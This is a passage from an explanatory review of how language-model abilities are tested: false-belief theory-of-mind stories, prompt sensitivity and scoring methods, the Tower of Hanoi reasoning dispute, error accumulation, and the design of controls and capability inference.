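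Hu, Sosa and Ullman also warn that altered stories can make models fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, a more cautious position than Ullman took in 2023. The alterations may require physical reasoning or more attention to detail. Putting a scene into words can also mislead, because readers assume that a writer mentions things for a reason. If a story points out that Sam cannot smell or taste what is in a transparent bag, a reader may suspect that she has to rely on the label, a hint that somebody watching the scene would not get.

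Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, studied how models compute their answers to false-belief tests, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B. They found a group of attention heads that tracked whether a representation differed from the current state of the world. These heads responded to false beliefs, to photographs that no longer matched the scene they showed, and to problems without natural language. So the model does not seem to solve false-belief stories only by recalling their usual wording, and at least part of its method is not specific to minds. Its success is good evidence that it can keep track of a mistaken belief, but weaker evidence that it has a special faculty for understanding people. The researchers leave open whether it also has mechanisms specific to beliefs.

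False-belief stories may also be easier for a language model than for a person. Strachan and colleagues point out that people have to set aside their own view of the world, which a model may not have in the same sense. But on false-belief stories from this study, the 54 open models tested by Hou and colleagues averaged 77%, compared with 98% for people.

### Altered stories and newer models

In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested reasoning models on seven of Ullman's alterations. They wrote new versions of the stories because newer models might have seen the originals in training. GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini got most of the alterations right, including one with a see-through shoebox full of toys. Claude did better with its reasoning mode on than off.

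Two alterations still caused failures. In one story, Adu puts a flower in a transparent bag, and Lin moves it to an aquarium while Adu is away. Only GPT-5 got partial credit for this story. In the other, the flower is on a chest, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. All four models incorrectly answered that Adu would look on the chest.

De Haan and colleagues think these stories require the reader to picture the scene. But the shoebox story also depends on what somebody can see, and the models had little trouble with it. The shoebox story states that you can see what is inside, whereas the flower stories leave the reader to infer what Adu can see and add that he does not know what happened while he was away. It is also unclear which moment the question is about. As he walks in, Adu may well expect the flower to be where he left it, but a second later he would see it somewhere else.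 In Ullman's story about the cat on the basket, John looks around the room first, but the new version leaves this out.

However, a summary of Claude's reasoning suggests that the reasoning did not involve timing. The summary describes the suitcase story as a "classic false belief task" and does not mention that the flower was in plain view. This looks like the habit that Ullman described, although such summaries do not always reveal what led to an answer. The researchers did not test people on the new stories. An easy next step would be to give both people and models a version in which Adu looks around the room. The researchers also tested older models, so the results do not show how the best models of late 2026 would do.

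The same paper reprints results that point to another misleading pass. They come from ParaphrasedToMi, a set of reworded stories in which a character's belief is sometimes false and sometimes true:

| Model | False belief (%) | True belief (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 |
| o1-preview | 100 | 36 |
| o1, high effort | 97 | 49 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 |

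The model o1-preview did well on false-belief stories but badly on stories in which the character was right. The false-belief score alone does not show mastery of the test, because a model that assumed every character was mistaken would score 100% on those stories. More reasoning widened the gap between the two scores in o3-mini. It does not always strengthen the bias toward assuming that characters are mistaken, since o1's true-belief score rose from 37% at low effort to 49% at high effort.

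Longer tests add other demands. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) reports that leading models often pass short false-belief stories but do worse than people on harder benchmarks. When a separate program kept a verified record of events, GPT-4o came close to human performance on two of these benchmarks, so much of its difficulty was in keeping track of events. But if such a record includes who saw each event, it also supplies part of the reasoning about beliefs. *EnactToM* (2026) finds that several models answer direct questions about beliefs much better than they complete tasks that depend on those beliefs. Those tasks also require planning and coordination, so the gap alone does not show that the models misjudged the beliefs.

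*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used games instead of stories, and players did better if they anticipated their opponent's moves. In one game, an employee repeatedly chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer, played by a computer program, chooses whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, it adapted to opponents of different sophistication and beat the human average, although people had only three seconds per move.

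GPT-4.1 earned much less than people in the employee game until the researchers told it to predict the employer's choice before making its own. It then predicted better than chance and did as well as people. Like GPT-4 on the faux pas test, it could make a useful inference but did not use it by default. The same prompt raised the earnings of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash by more than half, but Gemini's predictions were less accurate than chance, so better prediction cannot explain its higher earnings. The researchers found that groups that changed their choice more often tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped Gemini by making it less repetitive.

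## How wording, answer format and output limits change scores

One extra instruction raised GPT-4.1's earnings in the employee game, and Qwen2-VL's accuracy at naming ink colours ranged from 24% to 97% depending on how the question was worded. Wording also affects scores on ordinary AI benchmarks. A model can also lose points because its answer is not in the format the scoring program expects, or because a complete answer would be very long. A 2025 dispute about the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle, centred on answer length.

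### Measuring prompt sensitivity

To measure prompt sensitivity, researchers write many prompts that ask for the same thing, give a model the same questions with each, and compare the scores. The spread is the highest score minus the lowest. The standard deviation uses all the scores, so one freak result affects it less. Researchers who compare several models also check whether the models keep their rank from one prompt to another, often with Spearman's correlation:

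ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (K × (K² − 1))

K is the number of models and d is the number of places a model moves. For four models, ρ is 1 if the order stays the same, 0.8 if the top two swap places, and −1 if the order reverses.

An early study found that even punctuation could change scores a great deal. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the words of each prompt and changed only details such as capital letters, spacing, and whether the options were labelled with letters or Roman numerals. They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks, mostly with open models such as Llama 2. The median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, was 76.

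Changing the format could also change which model scored higher. When either the 13-billion-parameter or the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 led by at least two points with one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least two points with a different format. Both leads were statistically significant in 76% of these reversals, so chance does not explain most of them. A format that suited one model often did not suit another, so giving every model the same prompt does not guarantee a fair comparison.

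*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, tested 15 models with three prompts that differed in how specific they were. A typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 between prompts, only 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. Some models still moved by up to seven places in the ranking, because scores in the middle were so close that a change of 0.01 or 0.02 could move a model several places. The prompt hardly affected which models scored well and which scored badly, but a claim that the sixth-best model beats the ninth would depend on it.

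### Scoring answers by their meaning

Some of the sensitivity that researchers have reported comes from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They scored the answers by the usual automatic methods and also with a judge, a language model that sees the question, the correct answer and the model's response and decides whether the two answers mean the same. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the usual method put the accuracy of Google's small Gemma 2 model anywhere from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. According to the judge, Gemma averaged 90% with a standard deviation of only half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, but 12 scores that far apart would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5, so this is probably a slip for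 1.7.)

The table shows how consistent the ranking of the models was across templates. For the last column, people graded one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark and counted the questions it got right with every template or wrong with every template.

| Benchmark | Rank agreement, usual scoring | Rank agreement, judge | Same result with all 12 templates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86 |
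| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68 |

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of rigid scoring. This is convincing for NarrativeQA, where models answer questions about stories in their own words. The usual scoring method counts the words a response shares with the reference answer, so a correct paraphrase loses points. The mathematics benchmark also supports their conclusion. Its scoring program already recognises equivalent expressions, and replacing it with a judge made almost no difference.

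The dramatic result on ARC-Challenge needs a different explanation. The usual method for scoring multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities that the model gives to the options, without using a written answer. Switching to the judge therefore changed how the model answered as well as how the researchers scored it. As with the grammar tests, the two methods can give different results for the same model. Sclar and colleagues also used option probabilities for their main results, so some of their spread may have the same cause. But they found even larger spreads when they scored written answers by exact matching.

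Some sensitivity remained after the change in scoring. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the rank agreement among the four small open models was still only 0.50. Gemma's answers changed between right and wrong on nearly half the questions, and many of these answers may have been guesses that changed with the wording. More surprisingly, the ranking on the mathematics questions was almost perfectly stable even though GPT-4.1 mini's result changed on about a third of them. Its average can stay the same if the questions it gains with a new wording balance those it loses. Many researchers in the theory-of-mind debate studied a single test item, so they had no average in which such changes could balance out.

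Using a judge adds another prompt whose wording can affect scores. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the prompts in evaluations of this kind and found that scores changed substantially. The rankings changed on some tasks but not others. On one task, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third, depending on the wording, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus from first to fourth.

### Why scores differ between prompts

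If rigid scoring doesn't explain a wide spread in scores, the spread may be noise. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, however the tester words it. If the tester tries 20 prompts on a 100-question test, the best will typically score about 79% and the worst about 61%. With 1,000 questions, the figures would be about 73% and 67%. Real tests are usually somewhat less noisy than this, because the same questions tend to be hard with every prompt. A tester can estimate the noise by running one prompt several times and seeing how much the score changes. Noise of this size could explain many small differences between prompts, but not a spread of 76 points.

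Another possibility is that some prompts are unclear. A model may then correctly answer a different task from the one intended, as when Qwen 14B did 1-back instead of 2-back. Worked examples should help. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that across 50 models, sensitivity clearly fell when prompts included examples, though Sclar and colleagues had found that examples did not remove it. On MÖVE, more specific prompts also raised the average score, which suggests that the vaguer ones left out something the models needed.

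The ability itself may also be fragile, so that the model understands each version of a question but can answer only some of them. GPT-3.5 may have had this problem with the question about Mark and the cat. Both versions were clear, but a small change in wording made the wrong answer much less likely. If scores still vary widely between versions after the tester has allowed for noise and added examples, fragility is the most likely explanation.

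### The best, average and worst prompt

The most relevant score depends on what the tester wants to know. If the question is whether a model can do a task at all, the score on the best prompt is the most relevant, since Millière and Rathkopf's definition requires reliable success only under *some* conditions. For a company that wants to know how well a chatbot will serve its customers, the average score over the kinds of prompts customers write is more useful. The worst score matters more if a single failure would do serious harm, or if somebody might look for a wording that makes the model fail.

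The best score is also the easiest to inflate. In the example with 100 questions, a tester who tried 20 prompts and reported only the best would make a 70% model look like a 79% model, even though all the prompts were equally good. *ProSA* (2024), a study of prompt sensitivity, acknowledges that people could use such findings to produce cherry-picked reports. Testers can avoid this inflation by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another. In the example, the winning prompt would then score about 70%. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) is about how noise changes which prompt seems best.

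The same selection can make a model look worse than it is. A critic who tried 20 prompts could report only the lowest score, 61%, and one who tried a single prompt could get a low score by bad luck. Comparisons between models can also be misleading if the tester spends a week improving the prompt for one model and gives the other the first version.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of discs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Before moving the largest disc, the player must move all the others out of the way, and afterwards move them back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n discs need 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Five discs need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

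In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) used this and three other puzzles to test reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Claude almost always solved the tower with five discs but almost never with eight or more. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles got harder, but wrote less near the point where they began to fail, even though they were well below their output limits. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve problems and might be facing a fundamental limit.

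*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short reply written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiment. The models had to list every move, at about ten tokens each. Claude and DeepSeek could write at most 64,000 tokens, enough for 12 discs but not 13. Some models wrote that they were stopping to avoid making the answer too long, and the scoring program counted this as a failure. Lawsen also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution.

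The token limit cannot explain failures at eight discs, where listing the moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the models failed well before the limit, and suggests that they stop too soon because they underestimate how much they can write. In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the towers with more than 12 discs and added that the first wrong move for ten discs usually came at around move 100 of 1,023, which is too early for the models to have run out of space.

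Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs. They nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. This shows that the models could state the method, but not that they could carry it out. Writing this program is a standard exercise for programming students, so the models had probably seen it many times. Shojaee and colleagues answer that programs and other tools would reveal nothing about a model's own reasoning. The same disagreement arises over the use of code in the Stroop test and the letter-string analogies.

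### Giving up and asking for fewer moves

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, tested Lawsen's suggestion that models stop too soon. They gave six models towers of up to 12 discs and had a panel of language models sort the failures. In some, the model stopped and wrote that the answer would be too long, while in the rest it tried and got the answer wrong.

| Model | Failures in which it gave up (%) | Failures in which it tried (%) |
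|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4 | 26.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6 | 58.4 |
| o4-mini | 19.7 | 80.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7 | 89.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1 | 94.9 |

Lawsen was therefore largely right about Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, the two reasoning models that the Apple researchers examined most closely. But a model that gives up might have failed anyway. Igbinedion and colleagues found better evidence that giving up lowered scores when they trained a model on correct solutions that contained no such complaints about length. It then gave up less than half as often, and its accuracy rose more than when they trained it on all the correct solutions.

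Another way to remove the length problem is to ask for a few moves at a time. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight discs. Each answer was short, so an output limit, real or imagined, is not a good explanation. The researchers attribute the failures partly to limits in the model's thinking. But the model still had to make at least 255 correct moves, and splitting them into smaller requests did not help catch mistakes.

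### How small errors add up

If a model gets each move right with probability p, and one mistake spoils the solution, the probability of a perfect solution is p multiplied by itself once for every move. With 99.9% accuracy per move, ten discs give 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%. The table shows the chance of a perfect solution for other cases:

| Discs | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
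| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |

In the 99% column, success falls from 73% to 8% with only three more discs, although accuracy on each move stays the same. A sudden collapse is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped reasoning. The early mistakes that Shojaee and colleagues found also fit this explanation. A model with 99% accuracy per move would make its first mistake at move 100 on average, about where the models made theirs on ten discs.

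Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the number of steps H that a model can complete with a probability s of making no mistake:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, this rises to about 693 steps, and at 99.99% to about 6,931. An improvement too small to notice on most tests therefore lets the model complete tasks ten times as long.

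The formula assumes that accuracy never changes and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues found that the first assumption is often false. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named words one at a time and asked for the running total. Most models were nearly perfect at the first step, but even the best in one group, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, had a less than 50% chance of completing 15 steps. When the researchers inserted mistakes into the record of a model's earlier answers, the model made more mistakes afterwards, much as Gemma did in the n-back test. Recent reasoning models did not have this problem. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single answer, though adding numbers is a different task from moving discs.

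Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a constant error rate fits the data poorly. They propose that small errors in the attention calculation build up as a task gets longer, and that the model gives a wrong token only once the total crosses a threshold. Accuracy should then stay close to 100% for short tasks and fall steeply for longer ones, which would explain how Claude could be nearly perfect with five discs. They tested this on eight tasks, including one that asked for the first moves of a ten-disc tower and supplied a simple rule for choosing each disc. Their curve fitted well in nearly all cases, but other causes could produce a similar curve.

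Shojaee and colleagues also gave the models the method, and it did not help. They took this as a sign that the models could not reliably follow logical steps. Sinha and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same result. They argue that if a model fails in the same place when given the plan, planning was not the difficulty. They call the remaining difficulty *execution*, and argue that failures of execution are not failures of reasoning. This distinction excuses the failure if the tester wants to know whether the models understand the puzzle, but not if somebody needs 1,023 correct moves.

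The Apple researchers repeated this experiment with a puzzle in which red and blue checkers swap sides. This is weaker evidence because the algorithm they supplied tells the model to try every legal move and go back when it gets stuck, so the model still has to search for the solution.

If small errors are the problem, catching them should solve it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a separate request for each move and had the model answer several times, until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the only rival is a single wrong answer and the votes are independent, the right answer wins with this probability:

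1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

If each vote is 99% accurate, requiring a three-vote lead for each move gives about a 34% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves for 20 discs, and requiring a four-vote lead gives about a 99% chance. The researchers' system made every move correctly, and they found that fairly small models without a reasoning mode were good enough. They had divided the task into steps beforehand, so the model did not do everything itself, but it could clearly make the individual moves.

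### What still went wrong

Not all newer models have passed the tower test. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, gave six models puzzles of increasing difficulty. At the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded, while GPT-5 Pro and the other three "collapsed". The researchers use that word for an answer that is incomplete or that their program cannot read, and they count any departure from the required format against the model. The result does not show that GPT-5 Pro chose a wrong move, so a simple check would have been to ask it to put its answer into the right format.

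The river crossing failures are more interesting because some of these puzzles have short solutions. Several actors and their agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too. Lawsen noted that this is impossible with six or more pairs and three seats, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those puzzles. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs and two seats, which takes only 11 moves, and typically went wrong by the fourth. With 99% accuracy per move, it would have solved this puzzle about 90% of the time. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that such puzzles are rare on the web, so the model had seen few of them in training.

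Gemini 2.5 Pro easily solved the two-seat puzzles. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave it only solvable crossings, it could take as many as 100 pairs across with a four-seat boat. Four seats make the puzzle much simpler, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over one pair at a time. With four or five pairs and three seats, where no such routine works, Gemini often failed. Unsolvable puzzles and output limits do not explain these failures, since the puzzles have solutions and the answers are short. Some newer models do better, though. In tests by Utsho and colleagues, most models often failed at river crossings from the second level on, but Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro kept solving them.

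## How to design a control, and when a failure counts as a limit

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failure at the 11-move river crossing is hard to blame on the test. Most of the low scores in the earlier disputes are weaker evidence of a limit, because researchers raised the rival explanations only after seeing the results. Researchers can separate the explanations more easily if they design the test to do so from the start.

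### Planning the test

In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Melanie Mitchell draws six principles from research on animals and infants. Researchers should watch for their own tendency to see human traits in other systems, doubt every hypothesis (including their own), vary the test items, ask how a system gets its answers, separate performance from competence, and study errors and negative results. She thinks AI researchers largely neglect what may be the most important principle, which is to doubt a hypothesis and design controls that test alternative explanations.

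Her best-known example is Clever Hans, a German horse who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. He could do it even when his trainer was away, and an official inquiry in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans got questions wrong when the questioner didn't know the answer or stood where Hans couldn't see their face. Hans had been watching for small changes of expression that told him when to stop tapping. Sending the trainer away controlled only for cheating by the trainer, because Hans could still see the other questioners' faces.

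The same method works for failures. A researcher who wants to know why a model fails on a list of forty coloured words should first name the ability narrowly, for example as naming the ink when the word names another colour. The next step is to list what else the test requires, such as seeing small patches of colour, keeping one's place and understanding what "ink" refers to. Each item on the list is a possible explanation, and the researcher should write down what each one predicts before changing anything:

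| Change to the test | If the model cannot hold back reading | If the image encoder loses the ink colour | If the model misunderstands the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type out the list as text | Score stays low | Score rises | Score stays low |
| Add worked examples | Score stays low | Score stays low | Score rises |
| Replace the words with XXXX | Score rises | Score rises | Score probably rises |

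All three explanations predict a better score on the XXXX items, so those items only help to rule out the possibility that the model cannot see the colours at all. Each change should keep everything else the same, unlike the comparison of text and images on Raven's matrices, which also changed the puzzles.

The researcher also has to check that the model is doing the intended task. One good way is to compare its answers with those a specific misunderstanding would produce, as Hu and Lewis did for the n-back test. Another is to swap the labels on the answers, which takes little work. Hou and colleagues asked models to classify strings of letters by a made-up grammar and to bet one or two sweets on each answer. Of the 54 models, 37 always placed the same bet. Gemma 3 27B classified 87% of the strings correctly but bet low every time, as if it could not judge its own accuracy. They then reran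 51 of the models with the two bets labelled A and B, and tried both ways of assigning the letters. Thirty models chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, whichever amount it stood for, so most of the constant betting came from a preference for a label.

A minimum score on the task can be a weak check, because a model can pass it while doing little better than guessing. In the same study, 32 models passed the entry requirement for the n-back test, which was to report a match reliably more often for matching letters than for non-matching ones. Of these, 19 averaged below 60% accuracy across the two kinds of letter, where guessing gives 50%.

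Finally, people should take the same version of the test as the model, with the same instructions, examples and practice. This matters most for altered items, since people failed half of Ullman's altered stories when Strachan and colleagues later tested them. Sometimes the conditions cannot match, because a model always has access to the text in its prompt. The researcher can then at least say whether the difference favours people or the model.

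### Crossing format with conflict

Changing one factor at a time shows what each factor does by itself, but some factors matter mainly in combination. To find out whether images make a Stroop conflict worse, a researcher needs all four combinations of format and conflict. Here is an example with invented scores:

| | Congruent | Incongruent | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 98% | 90% | 8 points |
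| Images | 95% | 40% | 55 points |

The extra interference from images is (95 − 40) − (98 − 90) = 47 points. Someone who tested only images would attribute the whole 55-point drop to weak control. Someone who tested only incongruent items would find a 50-point difference between text and images, but 3 of those points come from images being slightly harder even without a conflict. Using all four scores removes whatever affects both kinds of item equally.

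The answer depends on the baseline, though. A model can get congruent items right by reading the word, so the 95% may hide trouble seeing colours. Suppose the researcher adds XXXX items, and the model names their colour correctly 97% of the time in text but only 60% in images. Measured against these items, interference is 7 points in text and 20 in images, so images add only 13. Most of the 47 points would then have come from poor colour vision.

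Percentages can also mislead near the top of the scale, where scores have little room to differ. One remedy is to compare odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. In the table, conflict divides the odds by about 5 in text and about 28 in images, so it does more harm with images on either measure. But if the image scores had been 80% and 42%, conflict would have lowered the score by 38 points with images and only 8 with text, while dividing the odds by about 5.5 in both. Images would then have increased the interference as measured in percentage points, but not in odds.

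Even a clear result does not prove that the image encoder caused the errors, because typing out a Stroop item also changes the conflict. A useful intermediate control would be a picture of the typed line, such as "word: RED, ink: blue", in black letters. If the model still scored about 90%, it could evidently read pictures of text, and its lower score on the coloured words would have to come from judging the ink or from the stronger conflict in those words.

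Some text versions of tests no longer measure the original ability. Hou and colleagues also adapted a test of how quickly people learn a list of 16 words, which they try to recall over five rounds. In the text version, the list stayed in view. The models recalled 13.5 words in the first round, compared with 7.2 for people, and did not improve afterwards. The researchers point out that the results measure neither learning nor retention, so they don't show that the models have excellent memories or that they cannot learn.

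### Why forty words are not forty trials

A study with 25 images of 40 words has a thousand answers to score, but they are not a thousand independent pieces of evidence. If a model loses track of the instruction early in one image, it may get most of the remaining words wrong, and a blurred image can spoil all forty. Statisticians describe this with the correlation within a group, ρ. It is 0 if two words from the same image are no more alike in their results than words from different images, and 1 if all the words in an image are right or wrong together. With k images of m words, the number of independent words that would carry the same information is:

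effective number = k × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, this gives 1,000 / (1 + 39 × 0.5) = 1,000 / 20.5, or about 49. If the model names 40% of the colours correctly, treating the words as independent gives a margin of error of about 3 points. The correct margin is about 14 points, so the true figure could be from 26% to 54%.

Longer lists would hardly help, because 25 images with this correlation can never be worth more than 50 independent words. Two hundred images of 40 words each would be worth about 390. A researcher who does not know the correlation can repeatedly draw whole images at random from the results, recalculate the score each time and see how much it varies. Hou and colleagues, whose 54 models came from only 23 families, drew whole families instead of images, because two versions of Llama or Qwen share much of their training.

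All-or-nothing scoring makes testers underestimate a skill because, as with the Tower of Hanoi, small chances of error add up when one mistake spoils the whole answer. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, call this amalgamation. For example, asking for ten simple additions and giving credit only if all are right makes a test harder without requiring more skill at arithmetic. Amalgamation does not explain the collapse on long Stroop lists, because those tests scored each word separately and accuracy still fell.

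### Inferring abilities from many tasks

If a task draws on many abilities at once, testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Researchers can instead give a system many tasks that make different demands and infer its abilities from its successes and failures. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a computer-controlled agent looking for a reward behind a wall in a simulated arena. The agent has to understand that a hidden object still exists (object permanence), remember which wall it is behind, and get there over ramps. A single failure could come from a weakness in any of these abilities. If the agent does well on other tasks that need complex navigation or a good memory, its most likely weakness is in object permanence.

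To do this formally, the researchers rate how much each task demands of each ability. A simplified version for two abilities is:

P(success) = f(A₁ − D₁) × f(A₂ − D₂), where f(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A is the agent's level of an ability and D is the task's demand for it. When the two are equal, f is one half. The formula multiplies the two results because skill at navigation cannot make up for being unable to see the reward. An agent whose navigation exceeds the demand by 2 but whose vision falls short by 2 has about a 10% chance of success (0.88 × 0.12). A program then uses Bayes' rule to find the levels of ability that best explain the agent's record. The full method also allows for random errors and for biases, such as a preference for turning left.

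Burden and colleagues applied this method to 68 agents from a competition. For agents that had passed between 20% and 70% of the tasks, the inferred abilities predicted results on new tasks better than the average score did. In a stricter test, one team invented 30 agents with known strengths and weaknesses, and a second team tried to identify those traits from simulated results. The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly. The method was good at spotting agents that had object permanence but failed for another reason.

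The program could not detect agents that imitated object permanence with a trick, such as going to the last place where the reward was visible. It was also wrong about an agent that had object permanence only in tasks with cups. The researchers had not given it data on which tasks used cups, and all the other tasks of this kind involved platforms, so it inferred that the agent lacked object permanence and was bad at platforms. The method can find only the causes that researchers have listed, and it cannot separate two demands that always occur together.

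Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) use a similar idea for language models in the final version of *General Scales*. They wrote 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences, and had GPT-4o rate 16,108 test questions on each. A model's ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. One small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. Both are supposed to test mathematical reasoning, so a reader could draw opposite conclusions from the two scores about whether the model can reason. The model's quantitative reasoning ability was 4.5 on the researchers' scales. GSM8K typically demands about 2, while the hard olympiad problems often demand 4 or 5.

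Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an account of this research, reports that the method predicted with about 88% accuracy whether models such as GPT-4o would succeed on new tasks. It was more accurate than the alternatives the researchers tried, but the figure is less impressive for a model that succeeds on most tasks. The scales cover only text, so a profile could not show that a model had misread a picture.

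### Looking inside the model

Millière and Rathkopf think examining the network is the best way to tell whether it lacks a mechanism or has one that something else overrides, but they warn that researchers can find information in a network that it does not use.

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows how misleading such evidence can be. Quirke studied attention heads, the separate sets of attention weights inside a Transformer, in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Removing five heads from a Qwen model damaged its answers about adding and subtracting clock times much more than its other answers. A simple classifier could tell from such heads what kind of task the model was doing. Restoring the normal activity of the most important head while the model read the question repaired 82% of the damage. These results could mislead a reader into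 concluding that this head determines whether the model adds or subtracts.

Quirke then copied the head's activity from an addition question into a subtraction question. This made the answer to the addition question more likely, but the effect was slightly larger when both questions used the same operation. The copied activity carried the general context of the first question, with no sign of a specific instruction to add.

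In the Stroop test, a classifier that finds the ink colour inside a model proves only that the information is there. Better evidence comes from changing the model's internal activity and seeing the right answer appear, as Gong did by partly erasing the other letters in the n-back test. Failing to find a mechanism is weak evidence that none exists. In some other settings, Quirke's method detected instructions that could be moved between prompts, but he does not rule out that the Qwen model stores its instruction in a part he did not test.

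### Whether any failure can be excused

With so many possible obstacles, a defender of language models could explain away every failure. They could blame the encoder when a model fails with images, or the prompt when it fails with text, since there is always another prompt to try.

A good excuse for a failure can be tested. If an obstacle caused the failure, removing it should raise the score, and if the score stays low, the case for a limit is stronger. Lawsen's complaint about output limits is partly right, because some models did give up on long answers, but it cannot explain failures on an 11-move puzzle. The excuse that some other prompt might work leads to no specific prediction and applies to every failure of every system, so it is no reason to doubt that a particular failure shows a limit.

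Psychologists have worked through disputes like this. Mitchell describes a 2007 study in which infants watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down. Nearly all the infants then reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that infants prefer those who help others. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the scenes with the helper. When they moved the bouncing to the other scenes, the infants preferred the puppet that pushed the climber down. The original study's lead researcher replied in 2015 that the new scenes made it harder to see what the climber was trying to do. Such objections could have continued indefinitely, but in 2024 researchers from 37 laboratories repeated the original experiment with many more infants and found no significant preference.

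Mitchell calls this a strong negative result for the original hypothesis. It does not prove that infants cannot judge social behaviour, since they might do so in some other test, but anyone who still believes they can will need new evidence. The dispute took 17 years. Researchers could settle similar disputes about language models much sooner if both sides agreed beforehand which conditions are fair and what score would count as a failure. Such an agreement would also prevent critics from attributing a success to practice after seeing it.

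### What supports a claim of a limit

A failure is good evidence of a limit if it persists after researchers have removed the obstacles proposed in rival explanations. The evidence is stronger if the supposed limit predicted which items the model would fail and which wrong answers it would give. A model that cannot suppress reading should answer with the printed word, and GPT-4o apparently did so on the mixed Stroop lists. But an encoder biased towards words would lead to the same mistake, so this pattern alone does not show which explanation is right.

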